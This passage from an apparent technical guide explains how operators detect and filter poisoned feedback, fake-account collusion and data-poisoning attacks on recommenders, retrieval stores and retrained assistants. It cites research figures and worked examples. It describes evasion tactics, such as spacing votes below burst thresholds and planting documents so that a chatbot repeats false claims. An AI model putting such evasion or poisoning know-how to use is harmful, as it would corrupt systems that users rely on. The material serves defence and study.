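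In a more realistic test, Guo and colleagues ranked the planted accounts among about 1.68 million real ones without using the clean copy. Staff would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones if they inspected them in order of distortion score, but only 907 in order of activity. Ranking by activity did so well because few real reviewers had as many as eight ratings in the data. The typical planted account had a higher distortion score than about 93 per cent of real accounts with exactly eight ratings.

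A weak attack can make the attackers look less suspicious than their twins. On products with enough low ratings to allow larger attacks, changing nine of the 30 ratings gave a ROC-AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.514 for six and 0.182 for three. Many of these blocks probably had lower ratings than the product's past reviews, so a few false five-star ratings moved them closer to the reference.

Guo and colleagues also tested a link score that counts how often an account shares products with the same other accounts. When some planted accounts showed only distorted ratings and others only repeated teamwork, the distortion score had a ROC-AUC of 0.624 and the link score 0.750. Putting the two scores on the same scale and adding them raised the ROC-AUC to 0.874.

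The researchers exclude attackers who use each account only once or can replace accounts almost for free, so the cost of accounts matters again. If a seller uses 40 new accounts to rate film 812 and then abandons them, the operator can see that the ratings are distorted but cannot use the score to tell the 40 false accounts from the 20 honest ones, because all 60 score 1.15.

### Attacks that need only a few accounts

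In recent attacks on recommenders, the groups of fake accounts to detect are very small. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promotes an item by pairing it with a second item that appeals more easily to the intended audience. The fake accounts interact with both items, so the recommender learns to associate them. If it is hard to interest fans of crime dramas in film 812, the attacker promotes a crime drama to them and links film 812 to it.

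The researchers used fake accounts equal to 0.1 or 0.05 per cent of the genuine accounts in each dataset, which meant between one and 15 accounts because the datasets were small. On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts put the target in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14 per cent of the intended audience, and five did so for 0.38 per cent. The figure was zero without an attack and also zero under a rival attack with the same number of accounts. On the MovieLens film ratings, a single fake account appeared to raise the figure from 5.8 to 6.2 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the figure without an attack varied by almost half a percentage point between two sets of runs.

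Mao and colleagues first tried an existing detector called Catch the Black Sheep, which spreads suspicion through the graph of users and items. Its ROC-AUC never exceeded 0.22, so it usually rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than genuine ones. Reversing its scores would have raised the ROC-AUC to at least 0.78 here, but an operator would have no reason to do that before knowing about the attack.

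A simpler detector scored each account by how often the pairs of items in its history occurred together across the whole site. It did better when every fake account contained both items, but the attacker could weaken the pattern by including both in only some accounts:

| Fake accounts | Share containing both items | Audience shown the target | Detector's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 |
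| 0.1% | 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 |
| 0.05% | 100% | 0.19% | 0.67 |
| 0.05% | 30% | 0.20% | 0.59 |

Even a ROC-AUC of 0.72 is of little use for finding ten fake accounts among 22,000 honest ones, because about 6,000 of the honest accounts would, on average, rank above a fake one.

These attacks may be easier to notice than one would expect from the tiny share of accounts involved. The book data averaged only about eight interactions per book, so ten fake accounts could easily have supplied half of the target book's activity. An operator would have had a better chance of noticing them by counting feedback for each book than by searching the whole site for a dense group. Mao and colleagues left out account costs, timing checks and fraud detection, and they warn that their results do not show what the attack would achieve on a large commercial site.

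*Meet Trick With Trick* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents METT, a detector for this sort of concealed or small-scale collusion. It looks for associations between users and items, tries to identify the attacked item early, and then separates fake from genuine activity in borderline cases. Compared with competing detectors, METT reduced false alarms by an average of 21 per cent for one type of attack and by 17 to 26 per cent for three others. If a competitor flagged 5 per cent of honest accounts and the reduction is proportional, METT would still flag about 4 per cent, or 40,000 of a million. In real data, METT also found honest users with duplicate behaviour, so near-identical histories do not prove that accounts belong to an attacker.

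### When the accounts belong to real people

Accounts that collude can belong to real people. In Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already earned "helpful" status but lost it after about a day. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals from this channel and one other. They could not show that the appeals changed the outcome, but subscribers who responded would have been real people with ordinary account histories.

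Community Notes limits the influence of like-minded voters without having to prove that they are colluding. As Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain, its algorithm separates a rater's ideology from a note's quality and displays a note only if it has support across ideological lines. In simplified form, it predicts a rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

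q + f × g,

where q is the note's quality, f is the rater's position on a scale of opinion and g is the note's slant. The algorithm estimates all three from the ratings.

Suppose raters at f = 1 find a note helpful and raters at f = −1 do not. Then q + g = 1 and q − g = 0, so q is 0.5. Another hundred "helpful" votes from raters at f = 1 don't change q. If both sides find the note helpful, q is 1.

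An attacker can exploit this by first voting like the other side. Suppose the attacker has as many accounts at f = −1 as there are honest raters, and uses them all to rate the note helpful. The average rating at f = −1 rises to 0.5 and q to 0.75. *Gaming Consensus* examines this kind of manipulation using X's historical data and reports that attackers could have pushed up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. It also shows that an "unhelpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, presumably because the algorithm attributes the disagreement to ideology. The researchers say they have added countermeasures to X's algorithm.

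In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), bad raters who made up 5 to 20 per cent of all raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice. The algorithm also suppressed many helpful notes because of ordinary bias among raters.

Requiring agreement between different kinds of user suits the transport assistant better than the film site. A correct timetable should satisfy passengers who disagree about other things, but horror fans may be the only people who like a horror film.

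### When coordination looks like real demand

A sudden group of similar contributions can be an attack or the first sign of a new interest. Pathak and Sharma (*Coverage Is Not Containment*, 2026) studied this problem in document stores, which some chatbots search for passages before answering. They added ten documents close in meaning to one chosen question. Each looked unremarkable alone, but together they filled all ten places in the search results. In a test of a complete question-answering system, the model repeated the attacker's false claim for 88 per cent of the chosen questions.

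The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise such groups as they arrived, and it easily distinguished them from ordinary uploads. For a harder test, they placed groups of genuine documents on one topic in similarly neglected parts of the store, as someone writing about a niche subject might. The classifier could not tell these from attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on a mixture of genuine uploads, it caught only 4.2 per cent of the attacks.

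A detector with access to later data caught every attack at the same false-positive rate. Genuine new documents came up for many different questions, while the attacker's documents came up almost only for the question they targeted.

Part of this result applies to votes. Pathak and Sharma prove that, for any detector limited to a given kind of evidence,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV,

where TV measures how far the evidence from attacks differs from the evidence from honest activity. It is 0 if the two have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can't have a recall above 11 per cent, however sophisticated it is. The same inequality holds for votes.

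But the overlap was measured only for documents. The classifier used only the documents and a fixed set of sample questions, whereas an operator filtering votes also knows which accounts cast them, when, and how the users reached the target. Votes are as hard to judge as the documents only if the attacker also imitates honest users in all these respects. An attacker with forty well-used accounts might manage that for a single target.

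An operator can hold a suspicious burst of votes for a cycle to see whether support continues, but attackers can fake that too. Pathak and Sharma warn that an attacker could submit artificial questions to make the planted documents appear to be in demand. On the transport assistant, the same accounts could both submit the questions and vote, so the operator should look for later support from accounts with no links to the original group.

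## Combining the signals and acting on flags

An attacker can evade any one of the five signals cheaply, but evading all five at once costs more because some of the evasions conflict. For instance, a seller who abandons every account after one vote leaves no links between accounts, but has to buy forty new ones for each film.

| Signal | Data needed | Attack caught best | Honest behaviour wrongly flagged | Cheapest evasion | Delay before it works |
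|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | Questions or rating patterns, a trusted set | Strange questions, such as the coin prompt | Rare topics, dialects | Ordinary wording | None once the trusted set exists |
| Contradictory labels | Other votes, verified answers or an earlier model | False votes on a fact that staff can check | Minority tastes, first reports of a change | Outvoting honest users on a rarely rated target | None with a verified answer, otherwise several votes |
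| Timing | Time of each vote, expected rate | A burst on one target | Launches, news, school groups | Spreading votes over weeks | One day for 40 extra votes, about eight days for five a day |
| Individual accounts | Each account's history | One account that lies about many targets | Newcomers, fans of obscure films | Lying about one target only | About ten votes on verified answers |
| Accounts acting together | Account, target and time of each vote | A seller who reuses the same accounts | Fans, regular commuters | Using each account once | Until the accounts share a second target |

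### How likely is a flagged record to be malicious?

Suppose a record is flagged for three reasons: it arrived in a burst, its label contradicts a model's prediction, and its account has often voted with the same group of accounts. To combine the flags, the operator needs each check's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. If the timing check flags half of all malicious records and 5 per cent of honest ones, its ratio is 10. Let the ratios be 8 for the label check and 5 for the shared-voting check.

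The operator starts with the odds of malice before any flags. If 0.5 per cent of records are malicious, these are 0.005/0.995. Each flag multiplies the odds by its ratio:

(0.005/0.995) × 10 × 8 × 5 = 2.01.

This is a probability of 2.01/3.01, or 67 per cent. The timing flag alone would give only 4.8 per cent.

The multiplication is correct only if the flags occur independently both among honest records and among malicious ones. Timing and shared behaviour often overlap. For example, when the 8:10 bus is late, forty annoyed commuters can set off both checks by voting within the same few minutes. If the shared behaviour only repeats the timing evidence, the probability is 29 per cent.

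Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. The operator can measure the overlap by looking only at records that already have a timing flag. If the check for shared behaviour flags 90 per cent of the malicious records in that group and 60 per cent of the honest ones, its remaining likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a record with both flags has a 38 per cent probability of being malicious.

A missing flag is evidence that a record is honest. The timing check fails to flag half of the malicious records and 95 per cent of the honest ones, so a record without a timing flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. If the other two checks flag the record, the probability that it is malicious is about 10 per cent. Ignoring the missing timing flag would give 17 per cent.

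A learned classifier can account for overlap between signals automatically. Logistic regression, for example, adds up the signals with weights chosen to fit past cases, and gives less weight to a signal that mostly repeats another. But the attackers in those cases must already be labelled. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems* (2021) compares three detectors of fake accounts: one that needs no labels, one that needs some and one that needs many. It recommends the one that needs some as the best compromise between accuracy and the cost of labelling. However, that detector failed to find fake accounts in data from Douban, a Chinese review site, when they made up 1 per cent of the total.

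The labels can also be wrong or out of date. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that attackers who change their behaviour can change the proportion of malicious cases. If that proportion fell from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the chance that the record with three independent flags is malicious would fall from 67 to 29 per cent. An operator who uses likelihood ratios can correct for this by changing the starting odds. To calculate the ratios, the operator can measure false-positive rates on verified honest records, but if there are few confirmed attacks, recall has to be estimated from simulated ones.

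### HoloScope

Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017), in *HoloScope*, combine three signals without any labelled attacks. Their method starts with a candidate group of accounts and calculates three numbers between 0 and 1 for each target:

- α is the share of the target's feedback that comes from the group.
- φ is the group's share of the feedback in the target's bursts, with tall, steep bursts counting for more.
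- κ measures how far the group's ratings differ from everyone else's.

The target's suspicion score is

P = b^(α + φ + κ − 3),

where b is 32 in the experiments. If all three numbers are 1, the score is 1. Lowering any one of them from 1 to 0 divides the score by 32. Here are three invented films, each rated by the same 40 accounts:

| Film | α | φ | κ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure film rated mostly by the group | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
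| Film 812, with 60 honest ratings | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Popular film rated as camouflage | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00003 |

The camouflage barely helps the attacker, because the popular film's score is almost zero. But the honest ratings of film 812 also protect the attacker by reducing the group's share of that film's feedback.

The method scores the whole group by

Σ P(v) f(v) / (n + Σ P(v)),

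where the sums run over all targets v, f(v) is the number of ratings the group gave to v, and n is the number of accounts in the group. Ratings count for more if activity on the target collapsed after its peak, as it does when a paid campaign ends. The method removes the least suspicious account, recalculates everything and repeats this until no accounts remain. It then reports the group that had the highest score along the way.

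Multiplying the signals resembles multiplying likelihood ratios, but P is not a measured probability. HoloScope weights all three signals equally and doesn't correct for overlap between them, even though a group that supplies most of a target's feedback will usually supply most of its bursts too.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how quickly an attacker can add N votes to a target without causing a suspicious burst or drop. Suppose that normal activity rises by at most S₁ and falls by at most S₂ per unit of time, and that the operator counts votes in periods of length Δt. The fastest attack that respects these limits rises steadily to a peak and then falls steadily, so its graph is a triangle with area N. It takes at least

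τ = √(2NΔt(S₁ + S₂)/(S₁S₂)).

For example, if a film's daily count normally rises or falls by at most two from one day to the next, a seller needs √80, or about nine, days to add 40 false votes without triggering the timing signal. An attack with four times as many votes takes only twice as long. The limit is also weaker for films with sudden surges of honest votes, because S₁ and S₂ are larger.

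The main experiments added fake ratings to real review data. The researchers chose 200 products with at most 100 ratings each and gave every one 200 fake ratings. They kept this number fixed and spread the ratings over more and more accounts, which makes the group harder to find. The accounts also rated other products as camouflage. On BeerAdvocate, a beer review site, the largest groups that each method still detected accurately were:

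| Evidence used | HoloScope | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 1,600 accounts | 250 accounts |
| Graph, timing and ratings | 6,000 accounts | 400 accounts |

The extra signals therefore let HoloScope find a group nearly four times as large and as thinly spread. Its advantage over competitors varied a lot between datasets. On Amazon reviews from mixed categories, it found a group of about 12,000 accounts, compared with 1,000 for the best competitor. On Amazon electronics reviews, the figures were 2,000 and 1,600.

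These attacks were very large. The fake ratings made up at least two-thirds of every target's feedback, and 6,000 accounts are almost a quarter of those in the beer data. The fake ratings were also all high and arrived in surges, which made them easier to detect from timing and rating signals. The results don't show that HoloScope would detect forty fake ratings of a single film.

The researchers also ran HoloScope on data from 2.75 million users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. They counted an account as malicious if it had disappeared from the site about three years later. HoloScope found 3,781 of 3,957 such accounts, while the strongest competitor found 1,963. But the researchers checked only accounts that HoloScope or a competitor had flagged, so nobody knows how many attackers none of the methods caught. Some honest people presumably also closed their accounts in those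 three years.

### What to do with a flagged record

Once the operator has a probability that a record is malicious, they can drop the record, give it less weight, hold it back for a cycle, send it to a person, or discard everything that arrived on the same day.

Suppose film 812 has 60 honest ratings, 12 at each level from one to five stars, for an average of 3. An attacker adds 40 five-star ratings on a day when 20 of the honest ones also arrive. The filter flags 36 of the false ratings, along with six honest five-star ratings because they look the same.

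| Response | Honest ratings kept at full weight | False ratings kept at full weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 40 | 3.80 |
| Drop flagged ratings | 54 | 4 | 2.93 |
| Give flagged ratings a quarter of the weight | 54 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Hold them back, then restore the six honest ones | 60 | 4 | 3.13 |
| Discard the film's ratings from that day | 40 | 0 | 3.00 |

Dropping the flagged ratings pushes the average below 3 because the filter also removes some honest high ratings. Discarding all of that day's ratings gives the right average here, but it loses 20 honest ratings and works only because the whole attack happened on one day.

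Whether to drop a record depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If keeping a malicious vote does h times as much harm as losing an honest one, the operator should drop votes whose probability of malice exceeds 1/(1 + h). This threshold is 50 per cent when the two errors are equally harmful and 20 per cent when keeping a malicious vote does four times the harm. The record with three flags exceeds both thresholds if the flags are independent, but if two of them overlap completely, its probability of malice is 29 per cent, which exceeds only the lower threshold.

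Giving a vote less weight is a compromise for uncertain cases. IMDb, the film database, accepts all votes but uses a different weighting when it detects unusual activity, according to a policy an employee quoted in reply to a complaint from the user VaDirector on the site's forum. Baker-Whitelaw reported in the Daily Dot that the 2023 remake of *The Little Mermaid* had an unweighted score of 4.7 out of 10 after a hate campaign, and a weighted score of 7.0. VaDirector objected that IMDb doesn't reveal how it calculates the weights, and argued that users who knew what it penalised would stop doing it. But attackers would also use that information to avoid being penalised.

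Holding votes back makes sense when better evidence will arrive soon. Google's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* describes systems that stop suspicious reviews before anyone sees them. An operator can hold back votes more easily than reviews, since users seldom notice whether a vote has entered the training data. The drawback is delay, which matters most for temporary changes.

Staff should get the cases where one check settles many votes, such as the dispute about the last ferry of the night. Disputes about whether a horror film is good are a poor use of their time.

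The crudest response is to discard a whole day's feedback. Galinkin points out that this returns the system to the previous day's performance, which removes the effect of a single bad day. But if many users are malicious every day, the operator will discard everything and the system will never learn. Deleting only the votes on the targeted item keeps most of the honest ones. Valve does this with off-topic review bombs on Steam, and according to Shacknews it also notifies the game's developer, who can then object.

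Public events make such decisions more frequent. Yelp, the review site, reported that incidents covered by the media or spread on social platforms caused a surge in abnormal reviews in 2025, when it placed 58 per cent more Media Attention Alerts on business pages than the year before. Many of the people behind such a surge are real users, even if they have never visited the business.

When the evidence is weak, the operator should prefer a response it can undo. The operator can return a dropped vote to the training data in the next cycle if it has kept the vote, the reason for the flag and the version of the detector. Suspending an account is harder to undo, because an honest user may not come back. Galinkin adds that a blocked attacker has a reason to open new accounts, so quietly ignoring the attacker's votes may work better.

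### How a filter can hide its own mistakes

Filters can eliminate honest minority opinions over several retraining cycles. Suppose 80 per cent of viewers on a film site honestly give a horror film five stars, 20 per cent honestly give it one star, and these proportions never change. The site keeps each vote with the probability its current model assigns to that vote, then retrains on the votes it kept.

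In the first cycle, the model predicts one star 20 per cent of the time, so out of every 100 votes, the filter keeps four of the 20 one-star votes and 64 of the 80 five-star votes. The model retrained on the remaining votes predicts one star only 5.9 per cent of the time, so the next filter keeps an even smaller share of the one-star votes from the same viewers.

| Cycle | One-star share of votes kept | Votes discarded | Accuracy of always predicting five stars, on votes kept |
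|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 32% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 24% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 21% | 99.6% |

The model's accuracy on all the votes has stayed at 80 per cent, but the operator sees a filter that discards fewer votes each time and a model that seems to become more accurate. If the site also stops recommending horror films to people who might dislike them, fewer of those people will vote at all.

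Real filters are seldom this harsh, but experiments have found the same kind of loss. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested EPIc, a defence against poisoned training data. EPIc removed nearly all the poison in some tests, but it also removed honest examples from under-represented groups because it treated them as strong outliers. The model performed worse on those groups, and its overall accuracy made the results look better than they were. Fleisig and colleagues likewise warn that filtering out too many supposed spammers distorts the distribution of labels.

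An alternative is to model the disagreement instead of deleting it. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that estimates a separate right answer for each group of labelers. In simulations, the method recovered the minority's answers with little loss of accuracy for the majority, even though the minority had supplied only a quarter as much data. It worked poorly when too few members of the minority had judged an item. The film site would first have to sort its viewers into suitable groups, and forty fake accounts that always agree might be mistaken for a minority with its own taste.

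In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a similar problem with the fraud filter at Stripe, a payments company. The filter blocked any payment with a risk score above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a new model with the same features and method, but it performed much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the filter, because Stripe never learned whether the blocked payments were fraudulent and so could not train on them.

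Stripe's remedy was to let a small random sample of suspicious payments through. In Manapat's hypothetical example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. Stripe lets 5 per cent of those (5,000) through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 similar payments, so the filter has caught about 80,000 fraudulent payments. It missed another 10,000, which scored below 50. The estimated recall is therefore 80,000/90,000, or 89 per cent, and the precision is 80 per cent. In a refined version, Stripe lets through more payments just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores.

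Cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, usually within about 60 days, but nobody disputes a false "like", so an operator's staff would have to judge a random sample of the flagged votes to estimate precision. If they read 200 and find 164 honest, the precision is about 18 per cent. They should also record which topics and groups the honest votes come from.

Stripe gives each of these payments a weight of 20 when it trains the next fraud model. An operator could do the same when training its detector, but should never do so when training the recommender or the assistant. If 36 of the attacker's votes were flagged there and 5 per cent got through with a weight of 20, their expected influence would be 36 votes, the same as without a filter.

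The operator also learns very little about recall from reading samples. On the service with a million votes a day, the filter with 90 per cent recall leaves 500 malicious votes among roughly 975,000 others. Staff who read 1,000 of the remaining votes at random would probably find one malicious vote or none.

### Testing the filter with simulated attacks

To estimate recall, the operator can add attacks of its own to real logs and count how many of the false votes the filter flags. A useful test has five steps:

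1. Divide the log by time. Set every cut-off using older records, for instance those up to the end of June, and test on records from July to September.
2. Add simulated attacks to a copy of the later records. Fill in every field, including how each user reached the target, and keep an unaltered copy for comparison.
3. Vary the attacks. They should range from five votes to several hundred, and from one evening to several months. Use both new and well-used accounts, and both popular and neglected targets.
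4. Tell the simulated attacker which detectors the operator uses and where the cut-offs are, and let it look for votes that score just below them.
5. For each attack, record how many false votes got through and how long the first alarm took. For honest votes, record the share lost in each group.

The split by time prevents the detector from learning about an attack before it happens. If the operator divided the records at random, a campaign in August could appear in both halves, and the detector would do well by recognising accounts it had already seen. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) examined this error in research on malicious Android apps, where published F1 scores reached 0.99. Using 129,000 apps from more than three years, they argued that time splits that would be impossible in practice and unrealistic proportions of malware commonly inflate such scores. An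 extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time, so the operator should repeat the test regularly.

The number of simulated attacks matters more than the number of false votes. Votes in the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, so one attack with 4,000 votes gives the operator a single observation. If the filter catches 90 of 100 independent attacks, its true success rate is probably between 83 and 94 per cent.

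Real logs also contain attacks that nobody has noticed. The test treats these as honest records, so any that the filter catches count as false positives. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the original records are malicious and the filter catches 90 per cent of those. A true false-positive rate of 2 per cent will then appear as 2.4 per cent, which is a small error, but a true rate of 0.1 per cent will appear as 0.55 per cent. Staff should read a sample of the apparent false positives before the operator relaxes a cut-off because of them.

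A separate table should break down losses of honest feedback by topic, language, account age and how often users disagree with the majority. The overall figure can hide a heavy loss on one topic, as with the night ferry. The test period should also include bursts of honest feedback, such as those caused by a film launch or a timetable change.

### Why crude attacks make a filter look good

The fourth step is the easiest to neglect. Many older attacks follow a fixed recipe that ignores the filter. Koh and colleagues found that such attacks were ineffective against the defences they studied, but attacks designed to pass those defences succeeded. The same filters would have passed a test that used only the older attacks. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists ten common faults of security experiments, including unrealistic assumptions about the attacker,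 tests confined to the laboratory and neglect of base rates. It suggests that a week is better spent reading about these faults than doing more tuning.

In recommender experiments, attacks that learn to imitate real rating histories are generally harder to detect than hand-written ones. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems* reports this for all three of its detectors. Detection also depends on the data. In *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023), one detector found most kinds of fake account fairly well on FilmTrust, a film rating site, but had difficulty on Yelp. Fake accounts were easier to detect where users had rated a larger share of the items. An operator therefore can't rely on a recall measured on another site's data, even for the same detector and attack.

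*AlignPoison* (2026) describes an attack on recommenders that generate suggestions step by step, much as a language model generates text. In its tests, Fraudulent Action Propagation, the method behind the Catch the Black Sheep detector, caught between 0 and 1.2 per cent of fake users when the cut-off was set to flag 1 per cent of honest ones. A second detector, which examined the recommender's internal activity, could distinguish honest histories from ordinary bandwagon attacks more easily than from AlignPoison.

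The first detector therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2 against this attack. If 0.5 per cent of users are fake, a flag raises the probability that a user is fake to only 0.6 per cent. An operator who used a ratio of 10, measured on cruder attacks, would calculate 4.8 per cent, and would repeat the error whenever they combined this detector with other signals.

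## Checking the retrained model before release

Some poisoned votes get past the filter because each one is harmless alone. In the night-ferry example, 12 false votes and one honest mistake outnumbered seven correct votes. If the operator removes one false vote, the wrong departure time still leads by 12 to seven, and the answer changes only after the operator removes at least seven. An operator should therefore test the retrained model as well as the votes.

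### Training with and without a record

The most direct way to find out whether a record does harm is to compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, called this Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). They developed it for SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. An attacker can send emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once users mark these emails as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. In one version of the attack, a training set with 1 per cent attack emails made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

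RONI tests each new message as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new message if the average harm exceeds a threshold.

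The training sets are small so that one message can have a visible effect. In a preliminary test, RONI caught every attack message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, adding an attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate test messages, while an ordinary spam message added at most 4.4 such errors. In a later, larger test, RONI also rejected about 3 per cent of ordinary messages.

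RONI needs at least five extra training runs for each record. SpamBayes mostly counts words, so each run is quick, but the larger test still took about a hundred times as long as ordinary training. A service with a million votes a day would need at least five million runs a day, which is far too many for a chatbot. The operator could use RONI only on a few records that the filter is unsure about.

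RONI also failed against attacks on a single email. Suppose a company wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use, so that the filter blocks the bid when it arrives. When Nelson and colleagues added 100 such messages to an inbox of 5,000, with the attacker guessing about half the words, the filter misclassified the target email 32 per cent of the time. RONI could not tell these messages from ordinary spam because the test messages did not include the future email. It would miss false votes about bus 14 for the same reason, unless the test included a question about bus 14.

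### Testing everything from one source

Testing records in groups takes less computation than testing them one at a time, and it makes their combined effect easier to see. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group records by origin, such as the account or device that sent them. The operator trains one model on all the untrusted data and another without one group, then tests both on trusted data. The operator discards the group if the model does better without it, then moves on to the next. This takes about one retraining per group, so if 2,000 accounts cast 100,000 votes, it takes about 2,000 retrainings, while RONI would need at least 100,000.

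A second version works without trusted data. The operator randomly splits each group's records in half between a training set and a test set. When testing a group, the operator leaves its records out of both sets, because otherwise the model would be scored partly against an attacker's own false labels. In a small simulation with 200 honest records and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poisoned records from the training data alone appeared to lower accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent. When the researchers removed them from the test data too, accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

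The main experiments used trusted data and simulated devices. Compromised devices sent only poisoned records, and honest devices sent none. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models. Its RONI column shows results for an improved version of that method.

| Records per device | Compromised devices | Perfect filter | No defence | Test by origin | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87.3% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% |
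| 10 | 20% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 50.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 50 | 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |

Testing by origin usually worked much better than RONI, but in the third row it was worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly discarding a large group can do a lot of damage. Their rule makes this mistake more likely because it discards a group whenever removing it improves accuracy, however slightly. With 120 trusted examples, a single answer changes accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so the rule could discard an honest group by chance. An operator should require a larger improvement, or repeat the comparison with different trusted examples.

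The researchers also left colluding sources to future work. If the 12 false ferry votes come from 12 accounts, removing one account has no more effect than removing one vote. The operator should therefore test linked accounts as one group. Grouping also makes the method practical for a large model, since testing a few suspicious groups takes only a few retrainings.

### Batches that prepare a later attack

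An attacker who can influence a model repeatedly may be able to hide the damage until a final update. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which early batches of data barely change accuracy but make the model fragile. A later "trigger batch" ruins its accuracy in a single training step.

To see how this works, let g be the direction in which the error on a new batch rises fastest, and h the same for the error on test data. A training step of size β moves the model against g, which changes the test error by approximately

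−β (g · h).

Normally the gradient of the loss on a training batch, g, and the gradient of the test error, h, point in similar directions, so training on one batch also helps with other data. If g is (2, 1), h is (1, 2) and the learning rate β is 0.1, one update lowers the test error by about 0.4. The attacker's early batches move the model to a point where the test error is still low but g and h point in conflicting directions. If g is now (6, −2) and h is (−4, 8), an update with the same learning rate raises the test error by about 4.

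In one experiment, an image classifier still had an accuracy of 82.1 per cent after 1,000 preparatory steps. One step on a trigger batch then reduced its accuracy to 27.7 per cent, even though that batch was clean. The experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices calculate training updates and send them to a central server. The attacker altered the updates directly.

The attack was weaker when the attacker could make only small changes to the training images. Under this limit, the trigger batch lowered accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, compared with less than three without preparation. When the attacker altered only a tenth of the images in each batch, accuracy fell by about six points.

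The attacker in these experiments could see the model's internal settings after every step. Ordinary voters can't, so the direct danger from votes is probably small. Still, the attack shows that an operator should test a model after its last update, because good results a day earlier don't prove that the next update is safe. Removing the trigger batch is not enough, since another batch might have the same effect on the prepared model, so the operator has to go back to a version from before the preparation began.

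### Comparing the model with an older version

Old versions can also help to detect this attack. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, noticed that an attacker designs poisoned images to mislead the current model, so an older version tends to react to them differently. They measure the difference by

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability that the older model gives to each possible answer and q is the probability from the current model. If the older model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.02. If the current model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 1.03.

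The older version has to be old enough for the scores to separate poisoned images from clean ones. In one network, clean images averaged 0.43 and poisoned ones 0.73 when the researchers compared the model with a version from four epochs earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With a version from 28 epochs earlier, the averages were 0.73 and 4.02. In another network, even a version from 24 epochs earlier did not help, with averages of 1.32 for clean images and 1.25 for poisoned ones.

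Zhu and colleagues adjust the pixels of suspicious images in small steps to undo the attacker's changes, rather than discarding the images, and stop once the score falls below a threshold. They used images in ten categories to compare this with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, and with a defence that corrects every image, whether or not it looks suspicious.

| Defence | Accuracy with clean data | Accuracy after the attack |
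|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| Correcting every image | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Correcting suspicious images | 84.7% | 77.3% |

The new method did best under attack, but gradient clipping gave most of the same protection and did better on clean data. On a harder task with 100 categories, the new method was 1.6 points better than clipping under attack and 5.2 points worse without an attack. Clipping therefore seems the better choice if attacks are rare.

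An attacker who knows about the detector can try to keep the score low, but doing so weakened the attack. Under the strictest limit the researchers tried, the trigger batch reduced the accuracy of an undefended model by 5 points instead of 30.

Before releasing a retrained version of the transport assistant, an operator can ask the old and new versions the same questions and see which answers changed most. The operator can then examine those answers as possible targets, though the comparison doesn't identify the false votes.

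### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

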